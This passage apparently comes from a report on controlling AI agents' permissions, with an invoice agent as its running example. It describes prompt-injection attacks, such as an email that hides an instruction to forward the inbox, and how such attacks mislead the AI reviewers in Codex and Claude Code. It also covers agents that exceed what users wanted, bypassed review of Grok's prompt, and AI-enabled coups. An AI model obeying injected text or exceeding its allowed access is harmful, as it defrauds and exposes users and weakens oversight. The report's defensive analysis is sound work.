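Lee and Lee would therefore treat a label as part of the policy. A central registry would hold the labels, two people would have to approve every change to a label, and the company would review existing agreements that use that label. The same label can appear in both a permission and a prohibition, so whether a change makes the label stricter or looser doesn't reliably show whether the change is safe. With the two-approver rule, the checking program flags all six reclassifications. In an earlier set of drafts, it also flagged all 30 drafts that only made a label stricter, so the rule creates extra work for approvers. Lee and Lee simulated the registry but have not built it.

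The experiment shows that small edits can have large effects, but not how often an agent would propose such edits. Lee and Lee constructed the edits to test the checks, made them one at a time, and used only one starting policy. The same author wrote the edits, the program that evaluated their effects, and the program meant to catch them. A second evaluator agreed with the first on test cases, but both could misunderstand the rules in the same way. No human reviewers took part, so the experiment records which edits were flagged for closer review but not whether a tired approver would have spotted the problem.

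### Narrowing freely, widening with approval

Progent offers a compromise, in which software may narrow a policy without asking but needs approval to widen it. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, then a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

The old policy must already allow every call that the new one allows. Any other revision is a widening, even one that removes a hundred permissions and adds one. A solver makes this comparison, as in the tools for Cedar, so the result does not depend on the language model's judgment.

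In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for those tasks, which widens the policy and therefore needs approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, and this change takes effect automatically because it narrows the policy. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this leads the model to propose adding the tool for sending email, the solver holds the change for approval.

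Between approvals, the set of actions the agent may take can only shrink. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo widened the agent's permissions, so the approver would not have much to read. However, their 1.0% attack rate comes from a test in which software approved every widening to imitate a careless user, so the protection came from the policies the model wrote, not from anyone's approval. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every widening, no attack succeeded, though someone reviewing a benchmark may be more careful than a manager with other work to do.

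The rule works unevenly on changes to the invoice agent's policy:

| Proposed change | Solver's result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower one supplier's limit to $2,000 | Narrowing | Larger invoices from that supplier wait for a person |
| Put that supplier's limit back to $5,000 | Widening | The director has to approve the same limit again |
| Raise everyone's limit to $25,000 | Widening | The director decides |
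| Check for changed bank details only at new suppliers | Widening | The director can see that the agent would skip a check |
| Remove every supplier from the policy | Narrowing | The agent stops paying anyone |
| Add a supplier to the separate approved list | No change | The agent can pay a new supplier without the director's approval |

People will get annoyed if they often have to approve restoring a limit. The model could instead propose a restriction with an end date, such as a $2,000 limit until Friday. The usual limit then returns without a new approval, and the agent can never pay more than the director agreed to.

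Narrowing the policy can also do harm, although Shi and colleagues treat it as safe because it only removes permissions. A supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice to get a competitor removed, and the competitor's invoices would then pile up in the manual queue. The distributor should let software narrow the policy but tell the accounts-payable manager each time.

Because the solver does not look at the supplier list, the director needs to approve additions to that list as well.

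The rule also says nothing about the first policy, because there is no earlier one to compare it with. In three of the four settings that Shi and colleagues compared, software accepted the first policy automatically. A company therefore needs a ceiling that the model cannot raise. Progent supports this with fixed policies, which people write and which apply to every task:

```
Fixed policy:  forbid pay_invoice when amount > 5000

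Task policy:   allow pay_invoice
                 when supplier == "Northside Packaging" and amount == 4180
```

Progent checks the fixed policy first, and the task policy only if the fixed one neither allows nor forbids the call. The director's $5,000 ceiling should therefore be a "forbid" rule, as in AgentCore, because an "allow" rule would let payments up to that amount skip the stricter task policy.

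This arrangement removes much of the disagreement between the two positions. The director makes the standing limit binding, and the model writes only temporary restrictions beneath it. Lee and Lee similarly let software turn an agreement into restrictions on tool calls, provided the restrictions are never looser than the agreement. A model could also draft the case for a $25,000 ceiling, but the director would have to approve the ceiling.

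### AI reviewers and their instructions

Progent lets a company choose who answers requests to widen a policy. In Codex and Claude Code, an AI model makes a related decision about whether the agent may take a particular action.

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks the user before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review turned on, a separate Codex agent answers these requests instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

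Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the mode would be the default for most subscription plans from August 2026, but that large organizations on the Enterprise plan could still choose whether to use it.

Each reviewer follows written instructions from several parties:

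| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes the template and a default policy | Writes the template and default rules |
| Administrators | Can replace the section about their organization | Can add rules that users cannot remove |
| Users | Can write a local policy, but the administrators' version takes priority | Can add their own rules and exceptions |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and results | User's messages and tool calls |

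Anyone who can edit these instructions has some administrative authority over the agent, even though the instructions are ordinary prose. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an organization's blocking rules are either "hard deny" rules, which have no exceptions, or "soft deny" rules, which developers can override by writing an "allow" rule in their own settings. An administrator who writes a soft deny rule against production deployments has therefore set a default that any developer can change.

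Claude Code does not accept classifier rules from a project's settings files, since a downloaded project could otherwise include its own exceptions. But the classifier does read `CLAUDE.md`, the file containing the project's general instructions to the agent, so people who can edit that file can influence it.

Claude Code can also draft some of the reviewer's instructions. Its `/auto-mode-setup` command reads the project's documentation and configuration, and details of commands the agent ran recently. It proposes a list of servers and services to trust, and sometimes new rules. The user accepts or rejects the whole draft, and can edit individual entries only afterwards. If the classifier has blocked several actions and the user has not listed any trusted services, Claude Code offers to run `/auto-mode-setup`.

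This is an influence channel in a widely used product. Suppose the distributor's engineer keeps getting blocked while working on the payment software and accepts a draft of fifteen entries. If one entry lists the live payment server as trusted, the engineer has loosened the reviewer's instructions, perhaps without noticing. An administrator's hard rules would still apply.

#### What the reviewers can see

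The two companies disagree about how much to show the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives neither the agent's explanations nor the results of its tool calls. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad decision and keeps out instructions hidden in files and web pages. But if an agent tries to cancel "job 123", the classifier may be unable to tell whether that is the user's job or one the agent guessed. Codex's reviewer is given more information, which helps with such cases but exposes it to more text that an attacker might have written. In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where someone could mislead it into approving a command.

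#### How well they work

Anthropic compared its classifier with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so an engineer protecting a company's payment system might do better. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an AI reviewer catches more dangerous commands than people who approve requests out of habit.

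The classifier did worse on a harder test, a set of 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. An early version of the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, an instruction to "clean up" some work does not authorize deleting its history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

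OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of real requests from the company's own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that in artificial tests it refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of actions in three kinds of attack that used hidden instructions. They do not consider it a security guarantee, partly because it is never shown what the agent does inside the sandbox.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test both products with hidden instructions. Anthropic reports that attacks on Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. None of the attacks on three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but fewer than 0.1% had succeeded without auto mode, so the classifier had few attacks left to stop. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

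#### What the reviewers do not check

An AI reviewer mainly checks whether the agent is doing what the user wants. It has no general way to know whether the user has the authority to ask for it. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them. In Claude Code, a user's specific request likewise overrides a soft deny rule. If the distributor's engineer tells a coding agent to change the payment limit from $5,000 to $25,000, the reviewer may approve the change because it matches a clear request.

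If the limit file is in the engineer's project folder, the agent can normally edit it without any review. Claude Code lets the agent change files in the current project without consulting the classifier, and Codex does not send actions inside the sandbox to Auto-review.

The distributor should therefore keep the file outside that folder and have the payment service reject any limit the director has not approved. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a managed deny rule for the file also blocks the action before it reaches the classifier, whatever the user has asked for.

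## Approval workload, periodic review and expiry

If the payment service accepts only limits that the finance director has approved, the protection depends on how carefully the director reads each proposal. A director with fifty proposals waiting may approve them all unread, and whoever drafted them then decides what the agents may do.

### How many approvers a company needs

Lee and Lee give a condition for whether a group of approvers can keep up with its work:

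`Nλ[π + (1 − π)e] ≤ KC`

The left side is the number of drafts that need careful review each period. Each of *N* teams submits λ drafts. A share π of the drafts are first-time policies, which always need careful review because there is no earlier version to compare them with. A checking program sends a share *e* of the other drafts to careful review. The right side is the number of careful reviews the company's *K* approvers can do if each does *C* per period.

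Lee and Lee use *N* for the number of companies that share trade data, but the arithmetic is the same for teams. The distributor is too small to have this problem, so suppose a larger company has 300 teams that run agents. Each team submits an average of 0.6 drafts a week, 5% of the drafts are first-time policies, and an approver can do 20 careful reviews a week. The teams then submit 180 drafts a week, of which 9 are first-time policies and 171 are changes. The rest of the calculation depends on how many drafts the checking program flags.

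| | Program checks only the policy text | Program also flags every change to a label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes flagged (*e*) | 0.368 | 0.7105 |
| Changes flagged per week | 62.9 | 121.5 |
| First-time policies per week | 9 | 9 |
| Careful reviews per week | About 72 | About 131 |
| Approvers needed | 4 | 7 |

A company with too few approvers falls further behind every week. If it has four and receives 131 reviews a week, about 500 drafts are waiting after ten weeks, and the approvers are under pressure to skim. Lee and Lee would cap the number of flagged drafts per approver and publish the length of the queue. The cap doesn't give anyone more time, but managers would see a delay instead of missing careless reviews. Lee and Lee would also limit how many drafts each participant can submit, so that nobody can flood the queue and block it. In their simulation, this limit raised the number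 of other participants' drafts that got through from 3,340 to 7,116.

Both values of *e* come from 380 drafts that Lee and Lee constructed, 290 of which were attacks. In a real company, most changes would be harmless. Lee and Lee estimate that if 90% of drafts were harmless and a tenth of those changed a label, the two values would fall to 0.048 and 0.173. The company would then have about 17 or 39 careful reviews a week, which one or two approvers could handle.

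Other assumptions make the workload look too small. When a company first introduces agents, every draft is a first-time policy, so it would need nine approvers whatever the checking program does. The formula also counts each draft once, although Lee and Lee's design requires two approvers for every flagged draft. If both read it in full, the four and seven approvers in the table become eight and fourteen. The simulation has drafts arriving at a steady rate, but real drafts come in bursts, and four approvers who are already busy 90% of the time have little spare time to handle them.

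### Reviewing locally

The company could have each team review its own drafts and send only some changes to a central group. Lee and Lee would send this group any change to a label, to the shared vocabulary that policies use, or to the checking program, because these can affect many policies. If such changes make up a share μ of all drafts, the central group has *Nλμ* changes to review per period.

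| Share sent to the center (μ) | Central reviews per week | Central approvers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 38 | 2 |
| 0.34 | 62 | 4 |

The same company needed seven when central reviewers checked everything the program flagged. The gain therefore depends on μ, which nobody has measured in a real organization. The two higher values come from the constructed drafts, and the highest includes changes to the vocabulary and the checking program as well as to labels. The teams still have to read everything else, but each team submits fewer than one draft a week and knows its own work better than a central reviewer.

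Local review suits Lee and Lee's setting because each company is protecting its own data. But a team inside a company often spends somebody else's money. The accounts-payable department, for example, should not be the only reviewer of its own payment limit. The company should therefore also send the center any change that lets an agent spend more. Sending these extra changes makes μ larger.

### Recertification

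A sound approval can become outdated if the suppliers, the staff or the agent's job changes, and nobody has a reason to reopen the decision. Many companies therefore use recertification, also called access review, in which someone periodically confirms or withdraws existing permissions. Regulations often require it. Groll (2025) explains in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* that companies usually ask an employee's supervisor to do the review, or else the person responsible for the application the employee can use.

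Some products now extend these reviews to AI agents. Ping Identity's *Agent Governance* describes a page where a reviewer sees each agent's properties and permissions and can certify the access, revoke it or allow an exception. The reviewer can also open the agent's activity history, add a comment, or forward the question to someone who knows the agent better. Okta's *Security access reviews* describes reviews that start after a security event instead of on a fixed date, with an AI-generated summary of the most critical problems. The summary saves time, but a reviewer who reads only the summary may miss important problems that the model left out.

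The quality of a review depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To authorize or not authorize*, interviewed people who review access and concluded that they need to understand the user's job and access history as well as the access itself. The line "invoice agent, payments up to $25,000" gives the finance director almost nothing to judge. A list of every payment above $5,000 since the last review might show that only four of the ten permitted suppliers send such invoices, which would be a good reason to remove the other six.

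The company also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. The software can leave the permission in place, remove it or pass the review to someone else. Leaving it in place is easiest because no work stops, but an unreviewed permission then stays active just like one that somebody has checked.

### How often reviewers withdraw access

Groll's book reprints a 2021 study of a real quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to make 71,464 decisions, an average of about 84 each.

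| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access kept | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Access withdrawn | 887 | 1.2% |
| No answer | 3,461 | 4.8% |

A low rate of withdrawal could mean that the access was mostly correct, but Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) doubt this in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*. They asked ten specialists in Germany how much of the access in medium-sized and large organizations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. This is far higher than the 1.2% withdrawal rate, but the two figures are hard to compare. The 22.8% is an estimate for organizations in general, and a company that reviews access every quarter may already have removed much of the excess.

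The 2021 study also looked for individual mistakes. The researchers trained a model to imitate each reviewer, then had the other reviewers' models vote on whether each approval was right, giving more weight to models of reviewers with more experience of similar cases. In one large application, this method flagged 33 approvals as suspicious, and the researchers and the companies' experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. The researchers had set the method to flag only the clearest cases, so the 30 confirmed errors are a poor guide to the total.

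One of those cases involved two employees who had left the company. Their manager knew this and withdrew the access he or she was asked about, but a system administrator, whom nobody had told, confirmed the rest. More careful reading would not have helped the administrator. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

Baumer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they knew which permissions were excessive. They gave 102 participants, mostly students, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of which were excessive. The participants took 22 minutes on average and removed most of the excessive permissions, but 21.6% of the permissions they kept were excessive, even though they had all the information they needed and no colleague would complain about losing access.

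The experiment also tested the effect of preselecting an answer. Participants kept 57.8% of the permissions with nothing preselected, 58.7% when the software preselected "accept", and 51.8% when it preselected "reject". Preselecting "reject" led people to remove more permissions, but it did not make them significantly more accurate, because they also removed more that the employees needed. Two participants accepted or rejected everything. The six who finished in six minutes or less did noticeably worse than average, though otherwise speed did not predict accuracy. Participants' opinions of their own performance predicted their accuracy, so a company could learn something by asking reviewers how well they did.

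Adding steps to the form may not make people think harder. One of the specialists described a company that required a written note with each decision, and said a user got past the check by typing question marks.

Access reviews can lapse even when reviewers think they should do more of them. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at universities and nonprofit organizations. One administrator sent out monthly lists of who had access. Two people who regularly received such lists checked them only once or twice a year, although they occasionally found somebody who should not have been there and said they would like to check more often. The people who decided who should have access usually could not look up who had it and had to ask an administrator for a report. A finance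 director who has to ask the engineer for the current limit is in the same position. The study is too small to show how common these habits are.

### What permission prompts show

The figures for AI agents mostly concern prompts, in which a user allows or refuses a single action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. The company's experiment with a planted dangerous command provides better evidence. Paid testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

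These figures carry over only partly to changes in an agent's policy. A coder may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon while trying to do something else, whereas a finance director who receives two proposals a month sits down specifically to read them and is accountable for the result. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people behave differently when the question is larger and comes up less often. Some of those users may just want different code, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Anthropic published all these numbers to argue for replacing prompts with its AI reviewer.

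The decline over a session is probably the most relevant finding, because it suggests that each additional request makes the next one less likely to be reviewed properly. That supports Lee and Lee's cap on the number of drafts per approver. The access reviews are a closer match in another way, since those reviewers also decided whether to keep a permission, but the permissions belonged to people. None of the studies, including Lee and Lee's, measured how often an approver catches a harmful change to an agent's policy.

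People who tire of approving single actions may also change the policy by writing a standing permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking.

### Permissions that expire

An ordinary permission lasts until someone removes it, so a forgotten one stays in place. If the company sets an end date, the permission lapses unless someone renews it, which in effect makes rejection the default when nobody responds.

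Forgotten permissions can be very expensive. Bauer and colleagues cite the bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee who had moved from monitoring trades to making them used access rights left over from the old job to trade far beyond the bank's limits. Exceptions, such as a $25,000 limit for ten selected suppliers, are especially easy to forget, and one administrator in the interviews tried to avoid them for that reason.

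Agents can also be orphaned, meaning that no one is responsible for them any longer. An employee who leaves stops logging in, but the agents they set up keep working. Microsoft, which sells software to manage this, warns that inactive agents can also keep their access long after their purpose has ended. Its software can identify orphaned agents and assign new sponsors, though a sponsor who inherits an agent automatically may not know about it. Ping Identity's product likewise supports naming a new custodian when the old one moves or leaves. Both products depend on being notified of the departure. Six of the 13 people whom Bauer and colleagues interviewed described cases in which nobody had told them about a relevant staff change.

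An end date works even if nobody reports the departure. A six-month permission can stay active for at most six months after the last person who paid attention to it leaves, and for about three on average if people leave at random times. One administrator in the interviews used the same method for temporary staff, whose access ended automatically on a date entered at the start. This worked well, but occasionally someone's plans changed, nobody told the administrator, and the person was locked out.

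The main drawback of expiry is that it can lock an agent out. For the invoice agent, the company can reduce this problem by having the higher limit fall back to $5,000 instead of stopping the agent altogether. Larger invoices then go to the clerks, and some may be late. Expiry also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Wei and Xiong note that withdrawing read access does not recall information that has already gone out.

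Renewals also take up approvers' time. If each of the 300 teams renews one policy a year, that adds about 6 careful reviews a week and brings the total to 78, just under the four approvers' limit of 80. If the teams renew every six months, the total rises to about 83. Shorter terms can therefore weaken review, because overloaded approvers will start renewing policies without reading them. Wei and Xiong list the economics of approval prompts among the open problems in controlling agents, and policy renewals involve the same trade-off.

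### The invoice agent over a year

Suppose the finance director agrees in January to let the agent pay up to $25,000 to ten suppliers because two clerks are on leave. The table shows what happens to that permission over the year, first with no end date and then with a six-month term. In both cases, the company reviews permissions every November and leaves them in place if nobody answers.

| Month | Event | No end date | Six-month term |
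|---|---|---|---|
| January | Director approves the higher limit | $25,000 for ten suppliers | $25,000 for ten suppliers until June 30 |
| May | Both clerks return | No change | No change |
| June | First term ends | No change | Manager asks to renew for the four suppliers that send large invoices; director agrees until December 31 |
| September | Accounts-payable manager leaves, and nobody takes over the agent | Ten suppliers | Four suppliers |
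| November | Review request goes to the manager's old address | No answer, so no change | No answer, so no change |
| December | Second term ends | No change | Nobody asks for a renewal, so the limit returns to $5,000 |

With no end date, the agent still has the permission the next year, although the reason for it disappeared in May and nobody is watching it. The November review should have caught this but went to someone who had left. With the six-month term, the company has to consider the permission in June, and the agent loses it in December even if nobody notices a problem.

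The term still leaves the agent unattended for about four months, when it could pay a false $20,000 invoice from one of the four suppliers. The distributor could shorten that gap by starting a review whenever a responsible person leaves and by sending unanswered reviews to the finance director. The value of the June renewal also depends on the evidence used to decide it. If the manager had asked for all ten suppliers again and the director had agreed without looking at the payments, the end date would have made no difference until December.

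Some permissions need less attention than this. The agent's permission to read a supplier's public catalog could have no end date and a quick check once a year, because forgetting about it would do little harm. That leaves the director more time for the few permissions that let the agent move money, and those should expire.

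## Insiders who are authorized to change permissions

The security administrator who sets an end date for the invoice agent's higher limit can also delete that date. The distributor can't avoid this entirely, because somebody has to be able to change policies. Security specialists use "insider" for a person with legitimate access who misuses it, makes an unapproved change, or loses control of it to someone else.

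### Four kinds of insider

| Insider | Example at the distributor | Effect of requiring a second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The security administrator raises the limit for a supplier that a relative owns | Stops the change unless the approver is corrupt or careless |
| Well-meaning | The engineer raises the limit on a busy Friday and plans to tell the finance director on Monday | Stops the change if software enforces the requirement |
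| Taken over | An intruder loads a new policy with the security administrator's password | Stops the change unless the intruder also has the approver's account |
| Executive | The chief executive tells the security administrator to exempt one supplier from the limit | Little, if the approver also works for the chief executive |

The first three can look identical in a log, which might record only that the security administrator's account changed 5,000 to 25,000 at 6:40 p.m. Finding out why can take weeks, so the company needs controls that work whatever the motive was. The motive matters more afterwards, when the company decides how to respond. Dismissing the administrator removes the threat if the administrator was dishonest, but if an intruder stole the password, the intruder can steal another. If the engineer skipped review because the director takes ten days to answer, the next engineer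 will probably do the same.

A chief executive usually has the authority to overrule the finance director about a $25,000 limit, and if the decision goes through the normal process, the company has a record of who made it. Auditors call it management override when a manager uses rank to get around a control. At the distributor, the executive might phone the security administrator and ask for the new limit to be loaded tonight without bothering the director. The administrator can refuse, but may fear losing the job.

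### Changes to Grok's prompt in 2025

The best-known recent cases come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot, Grok, replies to posts on his social network, X. Grok's behavior depends partly on a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user message.

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line after users complained. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was working as it should. His description of the system fits how xAI found the problem, since users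 could read the prompt, but nothing had stopped one employee from writing a change and putting it into effect alone.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got such an answer after posting a photo from a dog show and asking whether it was true. According to Newsday (2025), she told reporters that someone had evidently hard-coded the response, because the answers made nearly identical points, whereas chatbot output normally varies.

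xAI explained itself nearly two days after the change. In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, the company called the change unauthorized and said that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also said that someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompts. In February, by Babuschkin's account, the employee had simply not asked. In May there was a review process, but whoever made the change could get around it.

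xAI promised three things:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
2. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
3. It would have a team monitoring Grok's answers around the clock, to catch what automated systems missed.

At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated some code that feeds into Grok, and the update brought back instructions that the company had retired. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of how it traced the cause by experimenting with the instructions. The lines it blamed told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging, so in a thread full of hate speech, Grok produced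 more of it. This time xAI blamed a software update that unintentionally changed the chatbot's instructions, rather than a rogue employee.

#### How the promises held up

xAI's published prompts were incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in their history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) attributes such gaps to a manual publishing process and recommends updating the public copy automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Anyone who checked the published prompts before July 8 would have missed an instruction that soon caused trouble. A few days later, xAI changed its prompts again because Grok had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and this time Willison (2025) could link to the published edit.

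Outsiders cannot judge the added checks, because xAI did not describe them. The July update also shows that a company could keep that promise as worded and still fail, because reviewers who look only at edits to the prompt file will miss a code change that alters which instructions reach the model.

The monitoring was slow to have an effect. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., 16 hours in total. At least three hours therefore passed between noticing the problem and stopping it, which is enough time for a payment agent to do a lot of damage.

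#### What xAI did not disclose

xAI did not name the person who made the May change or give a motive. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company also did not explain how that person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved either. Newsday's report attributes the change to an employee, but the public evidence does not establish whether that employee was malicious, well-meaning or acting on someone's instructions. Grok itself told users that a rogue employee was responsible. This is no evidence at all, since a chatbot has no independent knowledge of who edited its prompt and may just be repeating the company's statement.

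These edits changed Grok's instructions but gave it no new tool or credential. A similar edit to the invoice agent's prompt could not get a $20,000 payment past a payment service that enforces the $5,000 limit. It could still cause harm below the limit, for example by telling the agent to treat every change of bank details as already confirmed. The Grok cases are more useful as evidence about change control, because a company that lets one person rewrite a prompt at 3 a.m. may be just as lax with its permission files.

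#### Changes from the top

Other changes to Grok in 2025 were apparently authorized. When Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The answer then changed to low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's. On July 8, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

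The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to versions of Grok running the prompts xAI had used at different times. They found that xAI had repeatedly adjusted the public version to favor conservative positions, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints.

Musk ran the company, so subordinates who had to approve his changes were unlikely to refuse. Review protects a company from employees who act without permission much more than it protects users from a leader who has permission.

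### The arithmetic of a second approver

Suppose a company has 20 administrators, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt, and that one person's honesty has no bearing on another's. The 1% is only an illustration. The chances for the whole group are:

```
At least one corrupt:  1 − 0.99^20            = 18.2%
Exactly one corrupt:   20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19    = 16.5%
At least two corrupt:  18.2% − 16.5%          =  1.7%
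```

If any administrator can change a policy alone, a single corrupt one is enough to expose the company, and the chance of that is 18.2%. If every change needs a second administrator's approval, and honest approvers always catch a bad change, exposure requires at least two corrupt administrators, and the chance falls to 1.7%.

| Administrators | At least one corrupt | At least two corrupt |
|---|---|---|
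| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Adding a second approver reduces the risk more than cutting the number of administrators from 20 to 5 does, and doing both lowers it to about one in a thousand.

Who can approve changes also matters. If only the finance director can approve changes from the other 19 administrators, a bad change requires a corrupt director and at least one corrupt colleague. The chance of having both is 1% × 17.4%, or about 0.17%. A corrupt administrator who can ask any of 19 colleagues is far more likely to find a willing one. However, requiring the director's approval delays changes whenever the director is away.

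These figures depend on the administrators being independent and careful, which they often aren't.

| Situation with 20 administrators | Chance that a bad change could get through |
|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 18.2% |
| Second approver, always careful and independent | 1.7% |
| Honest approvers accept half of bad changes | About 10% |
| 2% chance that a superior gets two administrators to cooperate | 3.7% |
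| Administrators can use each other's accounts | 18.2% |

Deference among approvers does more damage than anything except account sharing. If honest approvers accept half of the bad changes they review, the company is exposed in half of the cases with exactly one corrupt administrator (8.3%) and in every case with two. The real exposure could be higher, because a corrupt administrator will take the change to whichever colleague asks the fewest questions. A junior approver may also assume that a senior engineer has already checked everything.

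Collusion violates the calculation's assumption that administrators act independently. An executive who pressures two administrators makes both unreliable at once, even if neither would have done anything wrong alone. In the example, a 2% chance of such pressure more than doubles the risk. The calculation also overstates the risk in one respect, because two corrupt administrators have to find each other, and one who approaches the wrong colleague may get caught.

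With shared accounts, one person can both request and approve a change, which returns the company to 18.2%. An intruder needs only one password, and the log then records an approval that nobody gave.

### Evidence from fraud investigations

Fraud cases provide a lot of evidence about how trusted employees get past controls. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, in which people misused their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense.

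When asked for the main weakness behind each fraud, 33% of the investigators named a lack of internal controls, 19% an override of existing controls, and 18% a lack of management review. Investigators named override in 19% or 20% of cases at every level, from ordinary employees to owners. Executives' cases stood out for a poor tone at the top, which was the main weakness in 20% of them.

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Dismissed | Not punished |
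|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Executives may cause larger losses simply because they control more money. The longer duration is more informative because it suggests that people are slower to question someone senior, or that fewer people can.

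Two or more people took part in 49% of the frauds. In the example with 20 independent administrators, only about 9% of the companies with one corrupt administrator also have a second. The comparison is rough, partly because many accomplices work elsewhere. Other employees were the most common accomplices (48%), but 29% were vendors, who could submit a false invoice but could not approve a higher limit. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to rely on the 1.7%. Frauds with three or more participants had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for a person acting alone.

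The distributor could not screen out most of these people before hiring them. In ACFE's sample, 88% had never been charged with fraud, and 85% had never been punished or dismissed for fraud at work. Median losses rose with length of service, from $50,000 in the first year to $200,000 after ten years. A company should not exempt an administrator from review because everybody trusts them after a decade, even though they may deserve that trust.

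The way ACFE collects its data limits what anyone can conclude from it. Each investigator described only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the sample overrepresents large frauds. The investigation had to be complete and the investigator reasonably sure who was responsible, so frauds that nobody detected or solved are missing. About 43% of the cases came from the United States and Canada. An investigator who already knows how a fraud happened will also find it easy to name a control that would have prevented it.

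More importantly, the survey has no comparison group of organizations without fraud, so it cannot show how often a missing control leads to fraud or what share of administrators are corrupt. It also covers only people who enriched themselves. That excludes the engineer who skips review to help a colleague, an administrator whose account an intruder has taken over and, as far as anyone knows, the Grok cases.

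### Leaders who control AI systems

An executive who wants to misuse a company has traditionally needed other people's help, and some of them refuse or tell others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove a similar obstacle to seizing political power, which in the past has depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do the work of those people, a very small group might no longer need anyone's support.

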